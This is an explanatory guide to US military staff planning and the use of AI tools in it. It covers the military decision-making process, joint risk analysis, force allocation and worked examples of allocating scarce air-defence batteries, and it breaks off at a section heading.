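# Military staff planning with AI tools: setting priorities when resources are short and risk must be accepted

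## How a headquarters plans and which AI tools it uses

Military planning turns an aim, or an order from above, into instructions that units can carry out. This work is done in a headquarters, which is made up of a commander and a staff. The commander is the officer who has legal authority over the force and answers for its decisions. The staff are the officers who gather information, prepare options and write the orders issued in the commander's name. A planner is a staff officer who designs plans and recommends choices. Staffs in US headquarters now use AI tools for part of the reading, analysis and drafting.

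Richards and Arrington (2026) write in *The Machine Staff* that armies divide work among staff sections because no commander can absorb all the intelligence, unit reports, terrain and supply data that bear on a decision. One section follows the enemy, another current operations, another supply. Each keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of its own area. The supply section's estimate covers how much fuel the force has, how fast units burn it and on what day they run short. Shortages usually first come to light in these estimates. Richards and Arrington treat the running estimate as the basic unit of staff work because it is where staff turn raw information into a judgement that a commander can use.

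### The seven steps

A US Army headquarters uses the military decision-making process (MDMP) to turn an order from a higher headquarters into its own order. The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) contains the official text and replaced the planning chapters of an older manual. The process centers on courses of action (COAs), which are possible ways to accomplish a mission, each set out in enough detail to compare with others.

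In an invented example, a corps orders one of its divisions, a formation of ten thousand soldiers or more, to cross a river in three days. The division has enough bridging equipment for one crossing site, but two of its brigades each need one.

1. Receipt of mission. The order arrives, and the staff gathers its maps and running estimates and works out how much time it has. The product is a first warning order, a short notice that lets subordinate units start getting ready.
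2. Mission analysis. The staff works out the division's tasks (including those that the order only implies), its limits, assumptions, shortfalls and risks. The missing bridge goes on the list here. The products are a mission statement, the commander's first statement of intent, guidance for the planners and a second warning order.
3. COA development. Planners design several different ways to get across. Each COA comes out as a sketch and a written statement that matches units to tasks.
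4. COA analysis. The staff war-games each COA, playing it through move by move against the enemy's likely responses. The main product is a synchronisation matrix, a table of which unit does what and when, together with the points at which the commander will have to decide something.
5. COA comparison. The staff weighs the COAs against agreed criteria, such as speed or expected losses. The product is a recommendation.
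6. COA approval. The commander picks one, changes it, or sends the staff back to work. The product is an approved COA with a final statement of intent, and usually a third warning order.
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition. The staff writes the operation order, sends it out and hands the plan to the people who will run the operation.

Commander's intent is a short statement of the operation's purpose and of the situation that should exist at its end. Subordinates use it when the plan breaks down and they can't reach anyone by radio to ask. The main effort is the unit whose task matters most to success at a given moment, and it normally gets scarce support first. A commander who names a main effort is therefore also deciding who goes short. If the commander makes the northern brigade the main effort, that brigade gets the bridge and the southern one waits.

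Time is scarce too. The Army's rule of thumb is that a headquarters keeps one third of the available time for its own planning and leaves two thirds to its subordinates. With 72 hours before the crossing, the division takes 24 and leaves 48. The brigade takes 16 and leaves 32, the battalion takes nearly 11, and the companies that will paddle the boats have about 21. If the division takes 36 hours instead, the companies have only 16. *Appendix I* of an older Army manual adds that the staff must also allow time for rehearsals and for meetings where subordinates explain their plans. It tells commanders to send several warning orders, the first as soon as the mission arrives, so that lower units can plan in parallel.

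In practice, staffs often skip some of these steps. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (LSCO stands for large-scale combat operations), reports what Army trainers see when division staffs go through large exercises. In a division at war, one cell controls the current fight while a second prepares the next one and a plans cell works on what comes after that. Army manning tables give the plans cell nine people and the second cell five, in headquarters that can have more than 580. Harrell estimates that a well-manned plans cell should complete the seven steps in about two days, and says nobody should expect the full process daily, especially for several COAs. The trainers typically see plans go straight from COA development to targeting, with no war game in between. *Military Decisionmaking Process*, an Army lessons-learned handbook, also reports more generally that units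 often omit steps when they are short of time.

Much of the appeal of AI tools is that they might produce the sketches, tables and drafts quickly enough to give a staff time for the war game it now skips. But the staff might instead just produce more plans that nobody has war-gamed.

### Joint and NATO planning

Headquarters that command forces from several services use the joint planning process. Like the Army's process, it has seven steps, and the middle five are nearly the same. It begins with planning initiation, which may start from broad strategic guidance rather than the detailed order an Army division would have, and it ends with a plan or an order. The bigger difference is scale. The main users are the eleven US combatant commands, each responsible for a region of the world or for a function such as transport. They write plans for particular wars and also campaign plans, which link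 many operations and activities over months or years to strategic aims. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, say that US operational plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are printed. Tadross and Jonker work for Scale AI, a company that sells a replacement, so the figure deserves some caution.

NATO's tactical planning process closely resembles the MDMP. *Integration of AI into Tactical Planning Process*, a paper by Lastovka from Lithuania's military academy, reproduces NATO's own diagram of it. The process also has seven steps, but it splits mission analysis in two: the staff first analyses the order, then the factors that bear on it, such as terrain, the enemy, civilians and the troops available. The diagram also marks when a commander briefs the plan back to the superior who ordered it, which gives that superior an early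 chance to catch a misreading. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, by the South Korean researchers Park, Shim and Kim (2026), divides the same work into four parts: mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis and COA decision. The steps are similar enough across these armies that a tool built for one could plausibly help another, though the formats and the approving authorities differ.

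### Language models, agents and the documents they work from

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on an enormous body of text to predict, piece by piece, how a text continues. This ability lets it summarise, answer questions and draft text. An AI agent is software, now usually built around an LLM, that carries out a task for a user. For example, it might search a database every hour, compare the results with yesterday's and write up any changes.

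An LLM may have learned published doctrine in training, but it does not contain this morning's order. Staffs supply the missing material in a few ways. The simplest is to load the documents along with the question. Lt. Col. Scott McMahan, who writes Army manuals at Fort Leavenworth, told Task & Purpose (*Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*) that he can load ten, twenty or thirty reports and ask what they have in common. A second way is retrieval, in which software searches an approved collection and passes the relevant passages to the model. The Army's recruiting chatbot works from a curated collection of this kind, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. In June 2026 the Pentagon's AI office, then called the CDAO, announced that it was moving its search tool for policy documents onto the department's main AI platform.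 A third way is to connect an agent directly to operational databases. Park and colleagues sketch a planning system of this kind, in which an LLM interprets the operational plan and the system combines the result with intelligence on the terrain and the enemy. Their system is only a design, and they note that public evaluations of complete systems are scarce.

Even with all of this, the output can be false. The most common error McMahan's team finds is an invented source, such as a 1994 journal article attributed to a colonel who never wrote it, so McMahan has a person check every reference.

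Secrecy rules limit what staffs may load into AI tools, and combining documents can reveal sensitive information that none of them contains alone. This can happen when a planner short of resources asks where problems are likely. MeriTalk quotes Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, on a hypothetical case in which a system is given maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment dates. When asked which units will struggle in the next 60 days, it produces an assessment of vulnerabilities that existed in no single file.

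### Tools in service

The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War. A September 2026 executive order also requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the CDAO is now the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the new term does not mark a technical milestone.

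The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, is the most important fielded tool. It grew out of a 2017 project to spot objects in drone footage. It now merges many data feeds onto shared maps, tracks targets and recommends weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). All the US combatant commands use it, and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, readiness and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). In March 2026 the deputy secretary ordered officials to make it a formal programme, with its own steady funding, by the end of September. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands under a 1 October agreement. Some 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*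 (2026), and a Maven application has replaced their manual situation reports.

Maven also proposes courses of action (COAs), but these can be narrower than a COA in the MDMP, which covers a whole operation, including its supply, timing and reserve. In the public demonstration that DefenseScoop describes, Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, moved from a single detected target to a choice of the best aircraft or weapon to strike it. Evidence that a tool does this well is weak evidence that it can plan a whole operation well.

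GenAI.mil is the Department of War's general platform for LLMs. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, according to the department's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) reports that almost 1.7 million of some three million personnel had used it by July 2026. How many of them plan operations with it is unknown. ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, was added in August, and the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* also lists Grok. The Department of War's launch notice describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy work, including planning, policy and logistics. It offers chat, file uploads, project folders and custom assistants. It is not accredited for anything above sensitive but unclassified information,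 which rules out most real war plans. The department is working to close that gap. In May it signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

Ask Sage and Donovan are two other commercial platforms in this group. Ask Sage gives government users access to LLMs from several developers inside a secured environment, and the Army based a service-wide LLM workspace on it in 2024, before GenAI.mil existed. Donovan, from Scale AI, builds agents around an organisation's own doctrine and data to produce analyses, plans and briefings. Scale AI's *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense* lists authorisations for networks up to top secret, so staffs can in principle use Donovan on material that may not go into ChatGPT Mil.

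The model inside a planning tool can be replaced for reasons unrelated to planning. Park and colleagues cite reports that Anthropic's model Claude was used inside Maven. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that, after a dispute over permitted uses and a court ruling in September 2026, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. A staff may therefore end up planning with a different model from the one it tested its tool on.

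### Tools still in development

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European Commands. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that it does not select or strike targets on its own. The system appears to be still in development. The same announcement says testing will continue throughout "development and fielding", and the Department of War's list of projects describes agent development and experimentation, with a scope running from campaign planning to strikes. Officials intend to embed the agents in systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The programme has begun, but its value for planning is still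 to be shown.

Thunderforge is closer to the subject because it is designed entirely for planning at combatant commands. It is a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys prototypes from commercial firms, with Scale AI as a lead contractor. In January 2026, Tadross and Jonker still described agents that would run thousands of simulations overnight to test a course of action as a future capability. By the autumn, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* was advertising results from Pacific and European Commands and a 36% cut in planning time. That figure comes from a vendor's sponsored page, and faster planning does not necessarily produce better plans.

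Stanley told a conference in September 2026 that the war with Iran had exposed the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions stock, Defense One reports. Suppose Maven delivers that picture, and it shows that the missiles will cover the plans of two commands but not of a third. Someone must still decide which command should wait, for how long, and who will answer for what happens there in the meantime.

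## Establish who may set priorities and accept risk

When there are too few missiles for every combatant command's plans, the Secretary of Defense ultimately decides which command waits. Neither the planners who find the shortage nor the commanders who want the missiles can make that decision, though each commander must still decide what to do with a smaller share.

A staff should find out who may set each priority and accept each risk before it asks an AI tool to draft anything. A plan needs an entry under every heading, so an LLM can write that the command "accepts risk in the south" even if nobody has decided which area will go short. The sentence looks the same as it would if the commander had made that decision, and once the draft has gone through several staff sections, it may be hard to discover that nobody made it.

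### What counts as risk

US joint headquarters share an official method for describing risk, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Risk Analysis Methodology*. The 2023 edition covers the services, the combatant commands and the Joint Staff, which works for the Chairman, the most senior US officer. A new edition replaced it on 10 July 2026. The new edition has five "pillars", or parts of the analysis, instead of four, and adds definitions of risk of inaction, calculated risk and opportunity cost. Staffs should take their official wording from the new edition, but the 2023 text is still useful for its reasoning, especially how it separates the person who estimates a risk from the person who decides whether to accept it.

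The 2023 edition defines risk as the probability and consequence of an event that would harm something of value, often an objective in strategic guidance. The statement "the risk is high" is therefore incomplete, because it omits what might be harmed.

In an invented example, a regional command gets most of its fuel through one port, and a single Army air-defence battalion protects the port. The battalion is due to go home in a month, and the command wants to keep it for another six months.

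The first pillar, problem framing, identifies what is at risk, which here is the flow of fuel. The assessor (the person or team doing the analysis) and the risk owner agree on the criteria, the scale, the assumptions and whom to involve. The risk owner is the individual ultimately responsible for managing the risk. Examples from the Joint Chiefs of Staff are a service chief, a combatant commander, the civilian secretary of a military department such as the Army, and the Secretary of Defense (now the Secretary of War).

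The second pillar is risk assessment. The harmful event here is the closure of the port. Its source could be a threat, which is a state or group with both the capability and the intent to do harm, or a hazard, such as severe weather or political unrest. The assessor also looks for drivers, which are factors that affect how likely or harmful the event is, such as how vulnerable the port is, how quickly it could recover, and whether the enemy understands its importance. Resources are also a driver, so sending the battalion home changes the risk directly. A second fuel port would change it too, because redundancy is part of resilience.

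The assessor then rates probability on four levels: Very Unlikely, Unlikely, Likely and Very Likely. The two outer levels cover narrower ranges than the middle two, so they apply only to events the assessor is fairly sure will or will not happen. Consequence also has four levels: Minor, Modest, Major and Extreme. After Modest harm, the command could still achieve all its critical objectives at an acceptable cost. After Major harm, it could achieve only the most critical ones, at substantial cost. Assessors can also state their confidence, which reflects the quality of the information, the assumptions behind it and the size of any gaps.

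In risk judgement, the third pillar, the assessor first plots probability against consequence on a graph whose contours mark four baseline levels of risk: Low, Moderate, Significant and High. A decision maker then judges whether that much risk is acceptable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this judgement as ultimately qualitative, though it should rest on facts. Two commanders could both rate the danger to the port as Significant and still disagree about letting the battalion go, and more calculation would not necessarily prove either wrong.

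The fourth pillar is risk management, which means choosing to accept, avoid, mitigate or transfer the risk. The command could let the battalion leave and accept the risk. It could stop depending on the port, or spread its fuel over more sites so that an attack does less damage. It could have an ally defend the port, if the ally agrees.

Some smaller rules bear directly on machine-written risk tables. The risk owner standardises what the probability and consequence levels mean within a process, while the four risk levels stay the same across the joint force. An LLM that makes up its own scale is therefore doing part of the owner's job. An assessor may add "Trending Up" or "Trending Down" to show where a risk is heading if nobody acts. "Significant Trending Up" over three years means the risk is Significant now and could be High by the end of the third year. "High Trending Up" and "Low Trending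 Down" are invalid because no level is above High or below Low.

The probability scale also has no level for zero. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reason that getting from "very unlikely" to "impossible" could take an exponential increase in resources. So every realistic plan leaves some risk that someone with the authority to accept it must accept.

The terms added in 2026 address a different problem, which is that a table listing only the dangers of acting makes doing nothing look harmless. In ordinary usage, the risk of inaction is the harm that may follow if nobody acts. A calculated risk is one that somebody takes knowingly, after weighing the likely gain against the likely loss. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up. If the battalion stays at the port, the opportunity cost is whatever it would otherwise have done, perhaps defending another base or spending six months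 on repairs and training. Planners who ask a tool for the risks of a COA should also ask for the risk of inaction and the opportunity cost, because an accurate list of only the dangers of acting can still mislead a commander.

Software cannot be the risk owner, because the owner is an individual person. An assessor may well use an LLM to search reports for risk drivers or to draft the risk statement, but still has to agree the scale with the owner and tell the owner how strong the evidence is. If a tool returns "Moderate" without the scale or the strength of the evidence, the owner has very little basis for judging the risk.

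### Why a command and a service disagree

The 2023 edition separates risks by what they threaten. Military strategic risk is risk to national interests, while military risk is risk to carrying out the National Military Strategy. Military risk includes risk to mission and risk to force. Risk to mission is, roughly, the danger that a command fails at its task or succeeds only at an unacceptable cost. Risk to force is the danger that the services cannot supply enough trained, equipped and rested units, now or later.

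In the example, the regional command is concerned with the port, so it rates the risk to mission as Low if the battalion stays and Significant if it leaves. For the Army, which is concerned with the battalion, another six months abroad means late maintenance, missed training and probably some soldiers leaving the service. The Army may also have to send the next battalion early. It could reasonably rate the risk to force as Significant if the battalion stays and Low if it comes home. These opposite ratings can both be right because they measure different risks.

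They probably also refer to different years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use three overlapping time horizons: the near term (0 to 3 years), the middle term (2 to 7) and the long term (5 to 15). The command is worried about the next few months, while some of the damage to the Army may not show until the fourth year. The same driver can also raise risk in some years and lower it in others. If the Army retires old launchers to pay for better ones, the port is harder to defend next year and perhaps much easier to defend in year six.

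An AI summary could do real harm here. If one memo rates the extension as Low risk and another rates it as Significant, an LLM might well report "overall risk: Moderate", which describes neither the risk to the port nor the risk to the battalion. A useful summary keeps both ratings and states for each what is at risk, over what period and who owns the risk. Someone responsible for both risks, in this case the Secretary, then chooses between them. If planners load only the regional command's documents, the tool may miss the risk to force entirely.

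The Joint Chiefs of Staff want assessors to consider how an action in one region affects the others, and to link separate risks where the combination changes the assessment. If a third command is waiting for the same battalion, the question can become one of military strategic risk, because the answer depends on which region matters more to the country. Officers can advise on what each choice would give up, but the choice is a matter of policy and belongs to civilian leaders.

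Army risk management doctrine rates risk as Low, Medium, High or Extremely High, whereas the joint scale stops at High. A tool that merges an Army division's risk table into a joint plan could copy "High" unchanged and so overstate the danger. Someone who knows both scales has to convert the ratings.

### How commands get scarce forces

The services recruit, train and equip forces, and the combatant commands use them. The Pentagon matches the two through a system called global force management. According to the U.S. Marine Corps, the system dates from 2005 and is meant to let the Secretary make risk-informed decisions early enough for units to prepare. It's complicated. The Chairman has made it a special area of emphasis in officers' joint education, and the Army War College has published advice from William Donnelly to students who have to learn it.

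Planners need to distinguish between assignment, allocation and apportionment. Assignment places forces under a combatant commander on a standing basis. Allocation lends forces to a commander for a particular period and purpose. Apportionment identifies the forces planners may assume will be available when they write a plan for a possible war, and two plans may count on the same ones. An AI tool makes a serious error if it schedules two battalions from a list of apportioned forces as though they were on their way, because the plan will then look better resourced than it is.

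The Joint Staff reissued its manual on allocation in May 2026. In outline, a combatant commander starts a request by stating what capability the command needs, for how long, and the risk to mission without it. Most requests go into an annual cycle, and urgent ones go in as crises arise. The Joint Staff checks whether the need is real and whether the command could meet it with forces it already has. The services, and the commands that supply specialised forces such as special operations troops, then propose units and assess the risk to force. The Joint Staff compares the competing requests, senior officers from the services and commands argue over them, and the Chairman makes a recommendation. The Secretary decides. The Chairman cannot decide in the Secretary's place, because US law bars the Chairman from commanding forces.

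A request can be deferred at almost any point along this route. A commander may hold it back for a year because another need is more urgent. A service may offer a battalion in October when the command asked for it in June, or offer a smaller unit. The Secretary may approve four months instead of six, or turn the request down. A crisis elsewhere can also pull away a force that the Secretary has already allocated, leaving the first command's need unmet.

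These cases differ in who made the choice, and a planner should record that. A deferral ends on a set date or when a condition is met, such as the return of another battalion. An unfilled request with no date or condition is a gap. A drafting tool can easily hide the difference with a sentence like "Additional air defence will arrive in a later phase", which sounds like a decision when nobody may have made one.

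When the Secretary turns down the request for the port, the Secretary accepts a risk that the regional commander will bear. The commander must then decide how to respond, such as by moving the fuel or changing the plan. If the commander thinks the remaining risk is too great, the right response is to tell the Secretary. Quietly writing the plan as if the battalion were coming would amount to rejecting the Secretary's decision.

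The guidance containing the system's rules is classified and kept on the Pentagon's secret network (U.S. Space Force, 2025), so an unclassified LLM can draw only on the public manuals. ChatGPT Mil may therefore give quite a good answer about who normally decides, but its answer about which command currently has priority would be a guess.

### Does the system actually set priorities?

Critics writing in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, argue that defence leaders often lack the strategic direction they need to choose priorities consistently. Without a much larger budget, these leaders also can't provide forces for everything. The critics say that leaders hedge as a result, and that one of the most damaging ways they do so is by spreading US forces thinly around the world.

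Forces may end up spread thin through many reasonable decisions by competent people, without anyone having chosen that result. Each request comes with a plausible account of what could go wrong without the forces. Turning one down creates a visible risk in the next few months that a named commander has warned about. Giving every command part of what it asked for avoids an outright refusal. The damage appears later, as worn-out equipment and tired units across a whole service, and nobody can trace it to a single decision.

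A defender of the system could answer that forces are sometimes spread thin on purpose. A small force can reassure an ally or keep a base open, and if the United States put everything into its first priority, opponents elsewhere might take advantage. I think this is a fair answer where somebody has made that argument and accepted the loss of readiness, but it doesn't justify a spread that merely resulted from a round of compromises. Outsiders can't easily tell how common each case is, because so much of the process is classified.

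The critics put much of the blame on missing direction, which AI tools cannot supply by matching units to requests faster or more accurately. An optimiser needs someone to specify how much a shortfall in one region matters compared with a shortfall in another. If nobody does, the designers may weight all the regions equally, and the software will then spread forces thinly.

### What the commander decides and what the staff prepares

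Army doctrine makes a similar distinction within a single headquarters. The staff analyses and recommends, while the commander chooses and sets priorities for support. Commanders can delegate authority to subordinates, but they stay responsible for the outcome. An AI tool should be limited to the staff's role, and the officer who passes on its output is answerable for it as staff work.

Under the doctrine, commanders who approve a course of action state in their final guidance what risk they are willing to accept. They must get the higher commander's approval before accepting any risk that might imperil the higher commander's mission.

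In the river crossing, the division commander can give the only bridge to the northern brigade and accept that the southern brigade will cross a day late. But if the corps needs both brigades on the far bank by the third day to launch its own attack, the delay threatens the corps's mission, and the division commander has to take the matter to the corps commander. An LLM could be quite helpful here because it can quickly compare the division's draft with the corps's order. If a staff officer finds the conflict on the first day, the corps has time to look for a second bridge.

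A risk rating can also change who makes the decision. Army commanders commonly let subordinates accept lower risks and keep the higher ones for themselves. If a tool rates a night crossing as Medium when an experienced engineer would call it High, a battalion commander may accept a risk that should have gone to the brigade commander, who never hears of it. This error is worse than an ordinary mistake in a table because it skips the person most likely to catch it. A human should check any rating near the boundary between two approving authorities, and it's usually sensible to send the decision to the higher authority.

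Before drafting starts, a planner can put all this into a short list. For the two invented examples, it might look like this:

| Decision | What the staff and its tools can prepare | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which brigade gets the only bridge | Crossing times and likely losses for each choice | Division commander |
| Whether to accept a delay that endangers the corps's attack | A comparison of the division's plan with the corps's order | Corps commander |
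| Whether to ask for the air-defence battalion to stay | A statement of the need and the risk to mission | Combatant commander |
| Whether the battalion stays, goes home or moves to another command | The competing requests, with risk to mission and risk to force kept separate | The Secretary, on the Chairman's advice |
| Which region matters more to the country | Military advice on what each choice would cost | The President and the Secretary |

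The planner should give this list to the tool along with the source documents, and tell it to leave a marked blank wherever the person in the last column has not yet decided. Some blanks will remain when the draft is due, and the planner should take those questions to the commander or send them to a higher headquarters while there is still time for an answer.

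## Separate what can be calculated from what must be chosen

Before taking one of those blanks to the commander, a planner should work out how much of it is a choice. Some of it is usually arithmetic, and some is an estimate that specialists could improve. A staff that doesn't separate these parts may ask the commander to decide something it could have calculated. It may also settle a choice that belongs to the commander in a spreadsheet, which is worse because nobody is likely to notice.

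### Six batteries and three sites

In another invented example, a headquarters has six air-defence batteries, each with its own radar and launchers. It wants to defend a port, an air base and a city. The port needs three batteries, the air base three and the city two, so the headquarters is two short.

The first assumption is that a partly covered site gains nothing, perhaps because the enemy can fire enough missiles at once to overwhelm a smaller defence. There are 28 ways to divide six batteries among three sites. None covers all three, and only seven cover two. Those seven amount to only three different plans, because any plan that includes the city leaves one battery over, and under this assumption where that battery goes makes no difference.

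The best plan depends on how much each site is worth. The table shows how the three plans and an even split score under two sets of site values.

| Plan | Port / base / city | Spare | Port 5, base 4, city 2 | Port 4, base 3, city 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Port and base | 3 / 3 / 0 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Port and city | 3 / 0 / 2 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Base and city | 0 / 3 / 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Even split | 2 / 2 / 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

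The first set of values might come from an officer who thinks the war depends on supplies and aircraft, and the second from one who expects an allied government to leave the war if the enemy bombs its capital. They disagree about the plan, but neither made an arithmetic error.

The even split does badly under both sets of values because it fully covers only the city. The port-and-city plan fully covers both the city and the port, so it is better for any positive values. A planner can therefore reject the even split without asking the commander.

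Now suppose that partial cover does help. The first battery at any site adds 5 points of protection, the second adds 3 and the third adds 1. The even split scores 8 at each site, or 24 in total, while three batteries each at the port and the base score 9 + 9 + 0 = 18. The even split, which was hopeless when partial cover did not help, is now the best of all 28 plans.

Those totals treat the three sites as equally important. If the planner instead multiplies each site's protection by its value, the even split still comes first with both sets of values. It beats a 3-2-1 split by only 88 points to 87 with the first set, but wins easily with the second. So the two officers, who disagreed completely under the first assumption, should now choose the same plan.

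The staff should therefore find out how much protection two batteries give before asking the commander to rank a port against a city. Air-defence specialists can study that question with simulations and records of past attacks, and the answer might make the ranking unnecessary. The example also qualifies the complaint that leaders spread forces too thinly. Spreading them is right when the first units at each place provide most of the benefit, but wasteful when a small force achieves nothing. The same test applies to a campaign plan that gives every effort a share of the resources.

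### Waiting for two more batteries

If the all-or-nothing assumption was right after all, and two more batteries will arrive in 30 days, each of the three plans in the table can cover its missing site when they arrive. The commander is then choosing which site waits a month, which is much easier than choosing which site stays uncovered permanently.

How dangerous is the wait? If the chance of an attack on the uncovered site is 1% a day, the chance of getting through all 30 days without one is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 74%. That leaves about a 26% chance of at least one attack. (Simply adding up thirty 1% chances gives 30%, which is a little too high because it counts a month with two attacks twice.)

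The result depends heavily on the inputs. A daily risk of 0.5% gives a risk of about 14% over the month, and a daily risk of 2% gives about 45%. If the batteries arrive 15 days late, the original daily risk of 1% gives a total of about 36%.

These estimates can also change which site should wait. Using the first set of values, suppose that an attack on an uncovered site would destroy everything of value there. Leaving the city open at 1% a day has an expected loss of 0.26 × 2, or about 0.52. Leaving the base open at 0.5% a day has an expected loss of 0.14 × 4, or about 0.56. That's nearly a tie, even though the base is worth twice as much. (The staff must also check that the 5, 4 and 2 don't already allow for how likely an attack is, or it will count the likelihood twice.)

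A more serious weakness is that the calculation leaves out how the enemy may react to the gap. An enemy who notices the gap and knows it will close in a month has a good reason to attack now. So 1% may be a fair estimate while the enemy believes the site is defended, but far too low once the site is visibly empty. I would give the commander a range and state what it assumes about the enemy's knowledge.

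### The general form and its inputs

Every version of the example has the same mathematical form:

maximise w₁f₁(x₁) + w₂f₂(x₂) + w₃f₃(x₃), subject to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 6

Here x is the number of batteries at a site, f is the protection they provide, and w is the value of the site. The planner looks for the whole numbers x that give the largest total with at most six batteries. Changing the assumption about partial cover changed f, while the two officers disagreed about w.

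*The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011), written at the Naval Postgraduate School, similarly describes risk management as choosing the option that reduces risk most within a budget. Wall argues that an analyst cannot do this knowing only what might go wrong, how likely it is and how bad the outcome would be. The analyst also needs to know how the decision maker feels about the possible outcomes.

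Wall illustrates this with a forecast of what earthquakes might cost an infrastructure programme over 20 years. A decision maker who regards any cost above 20 units as a loss finds the risk significant, with an expected payoff of about −8.4. For a second decision maker using the same forecast but a threshold above roughly 27.8, the expected payoff is positive and doing nothing seems acceptable. Better geological knowledge wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they differ only on how much cost to accept before calling it a loss.

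In the battery example, the inputs sort out like this:

| Input | What kind of input it is | Where it should come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six batteries are available | Fact | A count of working units |
| The port needs three | Estimate, resting on a choice about how many missiles may get through | Air-defence specialists, using the commander's standard |
| A second battery adds 3 points | Estimate | Simulation and past attacks |
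| Two more arrive in 30 days | Estimate | The headquarters sending them |
| The daily chance of attack is 1% | Estimate | The intelligence section |
| The port is worth 5 and the city 2 | Value judgement | The commander, within guidance from above |
| A 26% chance of attack is acceptable | Value judgement | Whoever has authority to accept that risk |

The second row is the one I expect staffs to get wrong. "The port needs three batteries" depends on somebody's decision about what counts as adequate protection, even though it sounds like a fact about the port. A commander willing to let a few more missiles through might need only two. The shortage is two batteries, so relaxing that standard at both the port and the base would remove it, but an attack would then do more damage.

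The formula also contains a value judgement that doesn't appear in any row, because adding up the sites lets a well-defended port make up for an undefended city. A commander who thinks no population should be left undefended would reject that, and could add a rule that the city always gets at least one battery.

Adding up also assumes that defending one place doesn't change the value of defending another, which can easily be false in national strategy. NDU Press (2023), the publishing arm of the National Defense University, asks whether the United States should support Ukraine partly to show China what might follow an invasion of Taiwan, or save the resources for Taiwan. If the first argument is right, some of the value of supporting Ukraine is in Asia, and separate weights for the two regions would leave it out.

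### The weighted decision matrix

Staffs usually compare courses of action (COAs) with a decision matrix, which is simpler than an optimisation. They rank the COAs on each criterion, with 1 for the best, then add up the ranks and favour the COA with the lowest total. Marine Corps University's *6-16 Rank Comparison*, a training slide, recommends this method to minimise perceptual bias. In the weighted version, the staff multiplies each rank by a weight for the importance of its criterion before adding them up.

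Here is a matrix for the two plans that the officers preferred:

| Criterion | Port and base | Port and city |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps supplies and aircraft moving | 1 | 2 |
| Protects civilians | 2 | 1 |
| Leaves a battery in reserve | 2 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights | 5 | 4 |
| Total if the first criterion counts three times | 7 | 8 |

With equal weights, port and city wins. If supplies and aircraft count three times as much as each of the other criteria, port and base wins, and if they count exactly twice as much, the plans tie. The plans' ranks on each criterion are the same in all three cases, so the recommendation depends entirely on the weight, which a staff officer may have chosen without much thought.

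Army Chemical Review, a professional journal for the Army's chemical specialists, published a similar warning in 2016. In its example, two courses of action tie before weighting. Doubling the weight of the most important criterion favours the first by 4 to 5, and doubling that of the least important favours the second by the same margin. The article treats this as a matter of weighting correctly, and a staff indeed shouldn't weight a minor criterion above a major one. But sensible commanders can disagree about which criterion is the major one, and then there is no correct weighting for the staff to find.

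Ranks are a problem even when everyone agrees on the weights, because they discard the size of each difference. A COA that is ten minutes faster gets the same first-place rank as one that is two days faster. Adding a bad option can also change the winner. Suppose COA A ranks first and second on two criteria and COA B ranks second and first, so they tie at 3. The staff then adds a throwaway COA that falls between them on the first criterion and comes last on the second. A still scores 3 but B now scores 4, so A wins even though neither A nor B has changed.

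Brender (2025) says in *Risk-Decision Methodology* that staffs habitually produce the COA they were told to produce, plus two they expect to discard. Brender, a retired Army major who was chief of operations at the National Training Center, proposes comparing COAs by how much they reduce the two to four most serious risks. He prefers measured quantities, which are much more useful to a commander than bare ranks such as "first" and "second". In his example, shelling the enemy's air defences prevents them from firing for 60 minutes, and a deception plan does so for 30.

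I disagree with Brender about the weights. He says that risk to mission must always outweigh risk to force, that by how much is "completely at the planner's discretion", and that the staff should then select the COA with the least total risk. But few of a commander's decisions matter more than how many soldiers or launchers to risk for a better chance of success. Under this method, a planner could make that decision by choosing a weight of two instead of three, and the commander would see only the total.

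He also advises planners to leave out things they can't quantify, such as public sentiment. In the battery example, planners who did this would discard most of the case for defending the city without weighing it. Fear among civilians and an ally's willingness to keep fighting are hard to measure, but a commander may reasonably care about them more than about tonnes of cargo.

### Why multiplying risk scores can mislead

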